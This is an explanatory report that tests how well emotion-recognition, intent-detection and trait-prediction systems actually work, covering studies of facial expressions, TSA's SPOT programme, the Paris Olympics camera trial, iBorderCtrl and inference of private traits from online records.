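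The commercial program FaceReader scores each video frame for six emotions. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a test in which it classified 88% of expressions correctly in two sets of photographs, compared with 85% for human participants. The developer reports 96% for a later version. These are good results for classifying photographs, but they don't show how often FaceReader would correctly identify what a customer in a shop feels.

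A phone camera test has the same limit. The researchers told participants which emotion to display and counted that instruction as the right answer. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* reports that the software was right 68% of the time and three human raters averaged 59%. Both figures measure how often the instructed emotion was identified, and a participant can look sad on instruction without feeling sad.

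One recent benchmark contains 2,500 computer-generated portraits, and four psychology experts rated each of them for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, reports that the experts agreed little on most emotions. An AI model could score below or above the experts' level of agreement with one another, depending on how the tester extracted a rating from its answer. Even a perfect score would only show that the model can judge how a face looks, since the people pictured are not real and felt nothing.

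### How often an angry person scowls

Software can infer anger from a scowl only if angry people scowl often and other people rarely do. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls these requirements reliability and specificity, and reviews the evidence for the six most studied emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

The best figures on how reliably people's faces show their emotions come from the psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols, who combined 47 studies of 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. A larger version of their analysis, cited in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, covered 76 studies and 4,487 people and gave an average of 22%. People make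 the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but most people don't scowl when they are angry.

These figures could be too low for strong emotions. In many of the studies, researchers showed people photographs or short films in a laboratory, and a film clip may cause only mild anger. But studies of stronger feelings outside the laboratory have produced mixed results. Among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced the broad smile with raised cheeks that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study smiled this way while interacting with someone.

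Specificity is largely unknown because most studies do not report how often people make a face without feeling the associated emotion, but it does happen. In one experiment, preschool children who unwrapped a disappointing present, such as a broken pair of sunglasses, smiled and thanked the adult. Adults also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

To see how the two requirements affect a system, suppose a shop films 1,000 customers, 100 of whom are angry. If 20% of the angry customers scowl, and 5% of the others scowl because they are reading small print or facing the sun, a program that detects every scowl flags 20 angry customers and 45 who are not angry. Only 31% of its flags are correct, and it misses 80 of the angry customers. A better camera would not help, because the program already detects every scowl. If only angry customers scowled, every flag would be correct, but the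 program would still miss 80 of them.

The stereotypes don't even describe acting very well. In photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, the actors' facial movements varied widely. Of 13 types of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise were linked to particular facial movements with moderate reliability and specificity.

### The case for universal expressions

The idea that a few emotions have the same expressions everywhere owes much to Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. He asked people with little contact with the West to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and that the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions posed by Americans. In a 2014 survey cited by Barrett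 and colleagues, 119 of 149 emotion researchers said there was compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice.

Critics object to the way many of these studies tested recognition. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out that participants matched posed, still faces with a short list of emotion words or stories. People can often choose correctly from such a list by elimination. When researchers asked people in five small-scale societies to label faces in their own words, the results supported universal recognition in only one, by Barrett and colleagues' criteria. Recognising a posed face is also different from making that face when feeling the emotion. The review found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in remote societies.

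Cowen, Keltner and colleagues conducted a much larger study without posed faces, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used a neural network to look for 16 types of expression in six million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to occur in particular situations, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that people in different places make similar faces at events such as weddings and sports competitions.

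The study does not show what any wedding guest felt, because the researchers did not ask the people in the videos. The network was also trained to recognise the expressions using labels given by English speakers in India, according to ZME Science. The study's results therefore support claims about how expressions relate to situations, but a product that reports a guest's feelings needs further evidence.

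*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer, because it did collect people's own reports. Participants in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos, and the researchers analysed 45,231 of their reactions. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, but individuals differed greatly. Averaging over many viewers cancels out much of this variation. A film studio could therefore learn whether a scene is funny from the faces of several hundred viewers, but a manager looking at one employee's face cannot average out the differences between individuals.

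Both sides of the dispute want researchers to measure more than the face. In a commentary on the Barrett review, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the psychologist Jessica Tracy and her colleagues argue that expressions are meaningful even if they do not match six emotions one to one. They suggest studying the voice, head and body together with the face. Barrett and colleagues particularly want researchers to consider the situation the person is in. Neither position supports software that infers a feeling from a scowl alone.

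### Tests of newer systems

Some newer AI models do take the situation into account. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 on 36 videos of people making a bird feeder with help from a robot. Older software often mistakes concentration during such work for anger. Online participants described the emotions in the videos, and the researchers measured how similar each system's output was to these descriptions, with 1 as a perfect match. The better Gemini model scored 0.860, and a conventional system that listed an emotion and the visible objects scored 0.771.

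These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of correct answers. One of the conventional system's outputs was "neutral person, scissors, chair", so a system can score 0.771 without much insight into anyone's feelings. When the researchers compared only each system's single emotion word, the scores were 0.808 and 0.799, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's similarity to people's *own* reports was lower, at 0.693. The researchers also had a robot adapt its apology for a mistake to the user's apparent mood. People preferred this to a standard apology, though an occasional misreading does little harm in that use.

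El-Tawil and colleagues more directly compared what listeners hear with what speakers feel. They trained models on listeners' ratings of podcasts, then tested them on other recordings for which both listeners and speakers had rated the speaker's emotions. Their measure of agreement is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for one voice model and one text model.

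| Recordings | What the model predicted | Agreement with listeners | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues | Calm or excited, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Unscripted monologues | Negative or positive, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Acted conversations | Calm or excited, from the voice | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations | Negative or positive, from the voice | 0.45 | 0.42 |

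The voice model predicted fairly well how excited people sounded in the monologues, but it could barely predict how excited they said they felt. Better software may not solve this, because human listeners' ratings did not agree with the speakers' own ratings either. Results were much better for the acted conversations, but those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they too may have judged partly by how they came across. A supplier that tests only on acted speech could greatly overstate how well its product works on ordinary calls.

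When people talked about things that mattered a great deal to them, a language model's predictions of how positive or negative they felt reached an agreement of 0.8 with their own ratings. For unimportant topics in the monologues, agreement was close to zero. The same model had judged how important each topic was, so the result needs confirmation with human judges. If the result holds, a program might judge the feelings of a customer describing a family emergency more accurately than those of an agent reading out a refund policy.

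Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, tested older Gemini models on body movements and voices separately, using the labels supplied with the recordings as the right answers. The best model identified 71% of the emotions in body movements, compared with 77% for people. For voices, it scored 47% and people 45%. For negative emotions in body movements, the model scored 59% and people 77%, and none of the models recognised "hurt". A mental health service that relied on such a model could miss the patients who most need attention.

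*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) identifies two causes of such errors. Models tend to mistake rare emotions for ones that are common in their training data. They are also insensitive to the order of video frames, which makes it hard to tell whether a smile is growing or fading.

Wearable sensors measure the body directly, but their users must still infer the feeling. A wristband can record heart rate and sweating, and a tester can check both against medical equipment. Barrett and colleagues found that such measurements do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A racing heart may come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, which is also why polygraph examiners can mistake a frightened truthful person for a liar.

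### Culture, skin colour, age and autism

Results from one country may not carry over to another. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in the West. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese volunteers clearly showed the expected expressions when they copied photographs, but when they responded to emotional scenarios, they did so only for happiness and surprise. Software trained on the standard photographs would probably recognise the copied expressions much better than those made in response to the scenarios.

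Although cultures differ in how they interpret facial expressions, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that expressions of 12 feelings, including anger, fear, joy and tiredness, had shared meanings for people in six countries. A supplier may therefore be right that its software gives similar readings abroad, but people in all six countries can agree on what a face expresses and still be wrong about what the person feels.

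Skin colour can affect the scores too. In 2018 the researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs, and both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. One program rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players. Accuracy tests can miss this kind of bias. If the people who label the photographs see anger more readily in Black faces, and their labels are treated as correct, software that copies their bias scores higher than software that does not.

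Older people may also get worse results. Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial programs in 2019 and again in 2020, and all four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older adults. The programs may have changed since, but a buyer should ask for accuracy results by age.

Autistic people can express the same emotion with different facial movements from non-autistic people. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) recorded posed expressions from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. To show anger, the autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. The researchers did not test any software, but a program that looks for lowered eyebrows or wrinkles beside the eyes could well misread these faces. In *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness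 in autistic adults*, the software FaceReader classified expressions about as well as non-autistic participants did, but the researchers warned against treating its results as objective.

### Detecting a drowsy driver

Some face-monitoring systems have a narrower purpose, and testers can check how well they achieve it. Lorries already carry cameras with Visage Technologies software that looks for signs of tiredness or lost concentration in the driver's face, according to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026). A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time that the driver's eyes are at least 80% closed.

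To test software that warns drowsy drivers, researchers can keep volunteers awake overnight and put them in a driving simulator. They can record when the volunteers drift out of their lane or fail to react to a signal, then count how many of these lapses the software warned about and how many false alarms it gave for rested drivers. They don't have to judge what the volunteers were feeling, because these lapses are dangerous whatever the driver's mood. A driver whose eyes close for two seconds at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres without seeing the road.

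A drowsiness detector can still fail such a test. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, a glance at the dashboard can look like a closing eyelid, and some drivers react slowly with their eyes open. But the supplier can measure and reduce these failures. If the supplier adds a feature meant to detect angry drivers, the drowsiness results don't show whether that feature works.

### Call centres, job interviews and classrooms

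Call centres have gone furthest in using emotion recognition to judge staff. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in UK telecoms and finance call centres. They found that 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, which typically includes analysis of whether a call sounds positive or negative. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, which would be £80 on a monthly bonus of £200.

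Employers can reasonably argue that software can score every call, while a supervisor who listens to only a few may happen to pick an agent's worst ones. Scoring more calls reduces the effect of luck, but it does not correct a consistent error. If the program marks down a particular accent, an agent with that accent loses points on every call, and the average over 1,000 calls will be as unfair as the average over ten.

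Union representatives suspect that the software penalises some accents and disadvantages neurodivergent staff. Managers and suppliers usually reply that it analyses only the technical content of calls, but some workers have seen their scores fall without explanation. An employer could test for accent bias by having supervisors rate a random sample of calls without seeing the software's scores, then comparing the two sets of ratings for agents with different accents. Workers were less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. In some call centres, workers find it hard to get a score reviewed, and many managers barely understand how the scoring works.

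Other employers may follow. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show interest from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta in collecting data on how people feel at work. A patent shows what a company has thought about, and many patented ideas never become products. (EU law already bans most uses of emotion recognition from faces and voices in workplaces and schools.)

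Some companies have experimented with tracking job applicants' faces during video interviews. Barrett and her co-authors objected that such software can detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). HireVue, a large supplier of video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces because this added too little to what it learned from applicants' words. Even a correct reading might not help an employer, since an applicant who is nervous in an interview may be calm at work.

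Schools have tried using the technology to monitor attention. In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds and classified their expressions. A pupil who frowns at an equation may be upset or concentrating, and one who has learned to look attentive may be thinking about something else. A teacher can find out more by asking the class a question about the lesson.

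### Signs of a weak claim

Barrett and colleagues advise people who read emotion research to replace "accuracy" with "agreement" and "emotion recognition" with "emotion inference". The same substitutions work on a sales brochure, where "recognises emotions with 95% accuracy" becomes "infers emotions and agrees with the labels 95% of the time". A buyer can then ask who wrote the labels, and a supplier that cannot answer probably does not know what its product measures.

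A buyer should also be suspicious of software that must choose from a short list of emotions with no option for "none of these", because it will assign an emotion to someone who is just chewing. Another warning sign is a single accuracy figure with no count of false alarms. Results averaged over an audience are no evidence that a product can judge one employee. Results from actors are also weak evidence about anyone who isn't acting.

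The most useful test is to run the software on people doing the work it will monitor, ask them at random moments how they feel, and compare their answers with its output. They need to answer in private, since few people will tell their manager that they are bored. Self-reports are imperfect, because some people struggle to identify or describe their feelings, but they come from the person whose emotions the software is supposed to detect. A supplier that has compared its product only with onlookers' opinions can still honestly sell it as a guide to how someone comes across, which may be all that a person practising a speech wants to know.

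## Judging claims to detect intent from movement and demeanour

Suppliers of video software use "intent" for three tasks. The first is recognising something already happening, such as a fall, a fight or someone entering a closed area. The second is predicting a movement, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. The third is inferring a hidden purpose, such as that a shopper means to steal, a passenger is planning an attack or a traveller is lying.

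A video recording shows whether someone fell and, if it runs a few seconds longer, whether a pedestrian crossed the road. But a nervous smuggler can look identical on video to any other nervous air passenger, so someone has to open the bag to tell them apart.

### From body positions to an alert

To recognise a fall, the software finds each person in a video frame and marks joints such as the shoulders, hips and knees. It follows these joints from frame to frame (pose tracking), producing a moving stick figure. A sequence model, a neural network that takes in several seconds of these positions in order, then scores how closely the movement resembles the falls in its training videos. The hips drop quickly and stay near the ground in a fall, but also when someone flops down on the grass, so the model has to learn subtler differences.

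Software can detect some events without using a stick figure. To detect intruders, an operator draws a line across the picture, and the software raises an alert when a person crosses it. To measure crowding, the software counts the people in an area of known size.

A forecasting model uses the same kind of input but is trained on what happened next. Developers of driverless cars film pedestrians near roads, note when each one steps off the kerb, and train a model to predict that step from the second or two of footage before it. People rarely dispute the labels, because the footage shows whether each pedestrian crossed.

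A fair test compares the model with a simple rule that assumes everyone keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. Under that rule, someone 2.8 metres from the kerb who walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach it in two seconds. The model has to predict more accurately than the rule, perhaps by detecting that the person has slowed down and turned towards the traffic. Engineers often call the model's prediction the pedestrian's "intention", but it covers only the next few seconds and not the reason for crossing.

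Developers who want software to infer intent lack recordings labelled with what people actually intended. Terrorists, for example, are so rare that nobody has thousands of videos of them queuing at airports. Developers can film actors, who are only pretending, or collect clips that guards found suspicious, which train the software to reproduce the guards' suspicions.

### Eight events at the Paris Olympics

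France tested event recognition on a large scale around the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law let police and transport operators run the software, without facial recognition, on existing cameras at major events until March 2025. TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris Olympics are gone* puts the deployment at 200 cameras in the Paris region and up to 300 more in 46 metro stations. According to The Star's *Explainer-Olympics-How France plans to use AI to keep Paris 2024 safe* (2024), a person decided whether each alert was real and whether to act on it.

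*What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, by the data protection authority CNIL, lists the eight permitted events. In *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation, an official committee of politicians, independent experts and users of the system, then judged how well the software detected them.

| Event | Committee's view of the detection |
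|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a closed area | Broadly satisfactory |
| Movement against the normal direction | Broadly satisfactory |
| Too many people in one place | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain, needs improvement |
| Abandoned object | Uneven |
| Weapon | Uneven for firearms |
| Start of a fire | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

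The software did best on tasks that mainly required working out where people were and which way they were moving. It did badly on falls and fires, which a guard can confirm at a glance, so software can be unreliable even when its output is easy to check.

Some of these failures may be fixable. Each camera needs calibrating, and operators had only about four months to do this before the Games. The law also let them run the software only during qualifying events. However, the committee had trouble counting events the software missed, so even the better ratings come with little information about these misses.

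The alerts led to very few interventions. During the Games, the police relied on an exceptional number of officers on the ground, who could see most problems for themselves. Politicians later praised the security operation, but Dumortier (2026), drawing on the official reviews, reports in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that the software did not contribute significantly to its success.

The case for the software is stronger on an ordinary day. The national railway has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, which is more than 1,000 cameras per person. Even a mediocre detector could flag footage that nobody would otherwise see. All the users welcomed the technology, but the upper house of parliament, the Sénat, judged the results too limited to justify keeping or dropping it. A bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which the Assemblée nationale has examined, provides for another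 trial.

### Shoplifters and people at risk of suicide

Shoplifting software recognises gestures and infers from them that someone may be stealing. Products such as the French company Veesion's look for movements like a hand going from a shelf to a pocket or bag. The gesture is visible, but many honest customers put goods in their own bag before paying at the till, so theft becomes clear only when someone leaves without paying.

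Suppliers of software that detects shoplifting can report two very different accuracy figures. One is the share of alerts that show a real concealment, which anyone can check by replaying the clip. The other is the share that show a theft, which can be checked only by following each customer to the exit. Neither figure includes the thefts the software missed. A shop could estimate those by sending in actors to conceal goods on an agreed schedule, though actors may be clumsier than experienced thieves. Money saved is weaker evidence, because a shop that installs the software often changes its staffing or layout at the same time.

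In a hypothetical supermarket with 3,000 customers a day, 30 conceal something they will not pay for. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would produce 24 correct alerts and about 59 false ones. A guard who replays each clip for 30 seconds would spend about 42 minutes a day reviewing them, and could discard the obvious mistakes and watch whether the remaining customers pay. If staff instead confronted people straight after each alert, they would accuse about 59 honest customers a day.

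The balance of harms is different at suicide hotspots. The Home Office's pacing alert is an illustration, not a test result. Brian Mishara and colleagues studied recordings of people who attempted suicide in the Montreal metro. Pacing to and from the platform edge and leaving belongings behind helped to distinguish them from other passengers, but only in a minority of cases. A system that detected every instance of pacing would still miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

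It would also raise many false alarms. If 5,000 people cross a bridge each day and one in 500 paces, the system sends ten alerts a day, or 300 a month. Perhaps one of those 300 people is suicidal. The system could still be worthwhile if a trained person responds by asking whether they are all right, since the question is only a small inconvenience to the other 299 and a missed case can be fatal. It is much harder to defend if armed police respond, or if responders get so used to false alarms that they stop hurrying. A rail operator or council should count conversations and rescues as well as alerts. It should also count deaths at nearby sites as well as at the bridge, in case people go elsewhere.

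### Ninety-four signs at US airports

The largest field test of detecting hidden intent relied on human observers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, ran a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). It cost about $900 million from 2007 to 2012 and had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by the end of that period, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

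Officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related behaviour. Working in pairs, they watched the security queue, chatted briefly with passengers and added points for each sign that was unusual for that checkpoint. A passenger whose total reached a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a conversation, which together took 13 minutes on average. If the total then passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

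At the 49 airports that GAO analysed, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for these checks over two years. They passed about 8,700 on to the police, who arrested 365. If every arrest counts as a success, the positive predictive value was 0.6%. Most of the arrests had little to do with the programme's purpose of finding people who meant to do harm. The database's categories for arrests were forged documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, drugs, undeclared cash and "other".

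TSA officials said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely heard what became of them. Even if all 60 came from these airports and every person proved to be a terrorist, they would make up one referral in 1,000.

Officers also applied the checklist very differently. Their referrals ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of the 2,199 officers took part in no referrals in two years. TSA attributed differences between airports to their passengers, airlines and police. That may explain part of the range, but rates also varied widely among officers within some airports, and 21 of 25 officers told the auditors that some signs were open to interpretation.

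TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had better-looking evidence. It had commissioned a study that compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 supposedly chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition. Comparing with random selection was the right idea, because it shows whether the checklist adds anything to simply searching more people. But the two groups did not get equal treatment:

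- Officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less thoroughly.
- SPOT passengers already had enough points for a referral, while random passengers started with few or none. It therefore took less to send a SPOT passenger to the police, and only the police could make an arrest.
- Some officers did not select at random. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that position.

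In a smaller study of a similar programme abroad, published in 2010, security staff questioned more of the passengers whom observers had selected for their behaviour than of those selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that it came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

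The department rejected the audit's conclusions and called part of its statistical analysis "misleading". The auditors replied that they had first repeated the contractor's own method on the same data and obtained essentially the same results. They objected to the unreliable data and the study's design, problems that better statistics could not correct.

TSA then cut the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 signs. These included how a person swallows, how wide their eyes are open and, according to BuzzFeed, throat clearing and too much luggage. TSA cited 178 sources to support the list, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, which left 28 of the 36 signs with none. In a later review of airport security,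 GAO noted that TSA had data on how well its checkpoints and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection.

### Telling lies from the truth

Research on lying gives little reason to expect more from such a checklist. Across reviews covering more than 400 studies, people who watched others speak correctly distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to lying. In experiments, liars tend to move their hands and feet less, although many people expect them to move more.

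If observers are right 54% of the time about both liars and truthful people, and 5% of travellers lie, only 5.8% of the travellers they pick out as liars will be lying. Training may not help much. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, cite a study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7% accuracy, but a 2006 review of many studies found trained and untrained people equally good at detecting lies.

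Software has done better than people in some experiments. Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg (2018), in *Linguistic Cues to Deception and Perceived Deception in Interview Dialogues*, used people's language and personal characteristics to identify deceptive answers. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of lies found with the share of flagged answers that were lies, was 72.74%, about 17% better than the human interviewers' score. An answer's wording may therefore contain clues that listeners miss.

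As in the polygraph studies, however, most people in these experiments lie because a researcher has told them to, and they have little to lose. Some researchers have instead used videos of real trials and treated the verdicts as correct. The stakes in these trials are real, but a jury can be wrong, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, doubt that behaviour in such clips represents lying in general.

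Lie-detection products can be tested on real lies when there is independent evidence of the truth. Kelly Damphousse and colleagues asked people in a US jail about their recent drug use and compared the answers with urine tests. Software that analysed stress in the voice caught on average only 15% of those who lied. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on a three-year trial of a similar type of product and concluded that it was not useful. These results concern particular voice products, and other methods might do better, but a high laboratory score does not replace a check against something the speaker cannot control, such as a urine test.

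Asking better questions looks more promising than watching people more closely. In an experiment with simulated job interviews, Ashby gave novice interviewers software that helped them question candidates in more depth. They caught 68.8% of the deceivers, about twice as many as interviewers without the software, and made fewer false accusations. Detailed answers also give interviewers facts to check, which an odd blink does not. If a candidate claims to have worked in Leeds for three years, for example, the interviewer can check an employer and a street address.

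### The border guard on the screen

The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included an automated lie detector. Travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam before their journey. Software would score their facial movements and pass the result to a human guard, who would make the final decision.

In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) tested an early version on 32 people. Each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth, while the other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item in the case, such as soap powder that stood in for drugs. For each second of video, the software recorded 38 features, including eye movements and head angle. A neural network turned these into a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive),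 and the system averaged the scores over each answer.

The network classified about 96% of the video correctly when the researchers tested it on other seconds of footage from people it had trained on. That figure is nearly useless for predicting accuracy at a border, because each participant had played only one role, liar or truth-teller, and the network could score well by recognising the person. When the researchers tested it on people it had never seen, average accuracy fell to 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truthful participants.

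Those averages come from nine runs, each with one liar and one truthful person, and individual results ranged from 10% to 100%. By a standard calculation, the true average for liars could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to nearly 100%. The test therefore doesn't show that the software detects a new liar more often than a coin toss would. O'Shea and colleagues described the test as a first step with an untuned system and expected a larger, more diverse sample to improve the results.

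The project then ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but nobody has published how accurate the lie detector was there. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a false positive when a reporter tried it. One mistake is weak evidence, and about a quarter of honest travellers would get a false positive even if the detector were as accurate as it was in the laboratory.

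Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court granted partial access, covering general discussions of the technology's reliability, ethics and legality, according to his own account, *iBorderCtrl*. It accepted that other material could stay secret to protect commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice dismissed an appeal in September 2023, according to the law firm DeBandt's summary, *Breyer Case*. The case was about access to documents, so neither judgment decided whether the lie detector worked or whether a border force could lawfully use it.

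Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik took the laboratory figures at face value and applied the base-rate formula. If 5% of travellers lie, then:

positive predictive value = (0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) = 13.7%

If 50 out of 1,000 travellers were lying, the system would flag 37 of the liars and 232 honest travellers. If only one traveller in 1,000 lied, 0.3% of the flags would be correct. Half the flags would be correct only if about one traveller in four lied.

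### When an alert only directs a guard's attention

Supporters reply that nobody proposes to punish people because of an alert alone. Guards can't examine everyone, and a tool that is often wrong may still help them choose better whom to examine. This argument is reasonable, and it can be tested by counting the alerts each guard would have to handle and comparing what guards find when they follow alerts with what they would find through random checks.

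If a border post with those 1,000 travellers a day has five guards, the 269 alerts come to about 54 per guard. If each check takes 13 minutes, as at US airports, each guard would need nearly 12 hours. In an eight-hour shift, the five guards together could carry out about 184 checks.

| How guards choose whom to check | Liars among 184 people checked | Honest people checked |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9 | 175 |
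| From people picked by observers who are right 54% of the time | 11 | 173 |
| From iBorderCtrl's alerts, if its laboratory figures held | 25 | 159 |

On these figures, the software would nearly triple the number of liars among the people checked, which would help if a 13-minute check exposed them. No one would be available to deal with another 85 alerts a day. The benefit also depends entirely on a level of accuracy that a test of 32 people could not establish, and it would almost disappear if the software were only as accurate as ordinary human observers.

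Alerts can be few enough for officers to handle and still be of little use. SPOT's 61,000 referrals amounted to about one per officer every four weeks. At 13 minutes each, officers and passengers spent about 36 hours on referral checks for each arrest, not counting the time officers spent watching the queue.

How much evidence an alert needs depends on what the guard does next. A weak alert can justify glancing at another camera, because that barely affects the person on screen. To justify a 13-minute search, the alerts need to have been tested in a field trial. Staff in the trial must search flagged and randomly chosen people in the same way, without knowing which is which, and find what they are looking for clearly more often among the flagged. To detain someone, a guard needs evidence about that particular person, such as footage of them putting an unpaid item in a bag or a passport that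 fails inspection.

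## Predicting traits and conduct from records of behaviour

Shops, phone companies, websites and government offices keep records of what people do over months or years. Software can use these records to estimate someone's politics or income, or to predict whether they will have a child or commit a crime. The person does not have to be in front of a camera, and may never learn that anyone made the prediction.

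### From records to predictions

Developers start with people whose outcome they already know. For example, a phone company that wants to predict who will cancel a contract notes which of last year's customers left. It can turn each customer's history into features, which are numbers such as calls per week or complaints per year, or keep the events in order as a sequence, such as a price rise, a complaint and then a visit to a rival's website. A model learns which features or sequences tended to come before a cancellation, and the company tests it on customers left out of the training data.

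In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome they tried to predict. With so many models, the best test score is probably due partly to luck, so the researchers selected the best model using one group of people and measured its accuracy on another.

Routine behaviour is the easiest to predict. Suppose an office worker goes in on 230 of 250 working days. A rule that always predicts "at the office" is right 92% of the time, but it misses all 20 days when the worker is elsewhere. Those days are hard to predict because the worker's history contains few examples of them, and because the cause, perhaps a sick child or a cancelled train, may not be in the records.

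A model can be highly accurate simply because what it predicts changes little over time. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of the h-index, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations. It accumulates over a career, so an old value predicts a later one well even if the model has learned nothing about the researcher's future work. A buyer should ask how much better a product does than a simple rule such as "the same as last year", an improvement that weather forecasters call "skill".

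### Facebook Likes

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a record as simple as the pages someone has "liked" on Facebook can be used to predict traits such as sexual orientation, political views and personality. Their data formed a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each page. Nearly all of it was empty, because each person had liked only a tiny share of the pages. They condensed the table by combining pages with similar fans into broader patterns, then looked for links between those patterns and each trait.

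For traits with two possible answers, the best-known figures are AUCs, not percentages of people classified correctly. For personality, *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) cites research in which predictions from online records correlated at 0.30 to 0.40 with people's traits. Links between personality and behaviour are usually about that strong. If scores are roughly normally distributed, such a model would correctly pick the more extraverted of two random people 60% to 63% of the time.

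The same study notes that Facebook no longer lets advertisers explicitly target people by political or sexual orientation, but a model that learns who responds to an advert can still pick up these traits. Records that do not look sensitive can also reveal private traits. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), which examines music playlists, lists earlier work that linked such traits to emoji use and to data from video games.

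### Inferring traits from ordinary text

The Facebook researchers needed thousands of people with known traits to train their models. A language model has already learned from so much text that someone can give it a stranger's posts and ask how old the writer is. According to *Position* (2025), Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can work out people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contains no direct identifiers.

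*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after coming home from school. Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, and the other details also suggest the Gulf. A pupil aged 12 to 17 in 2010 would be 28 to 33 in 2026. None of these details identifies the writer, but together they suggest a city and an approximate age.

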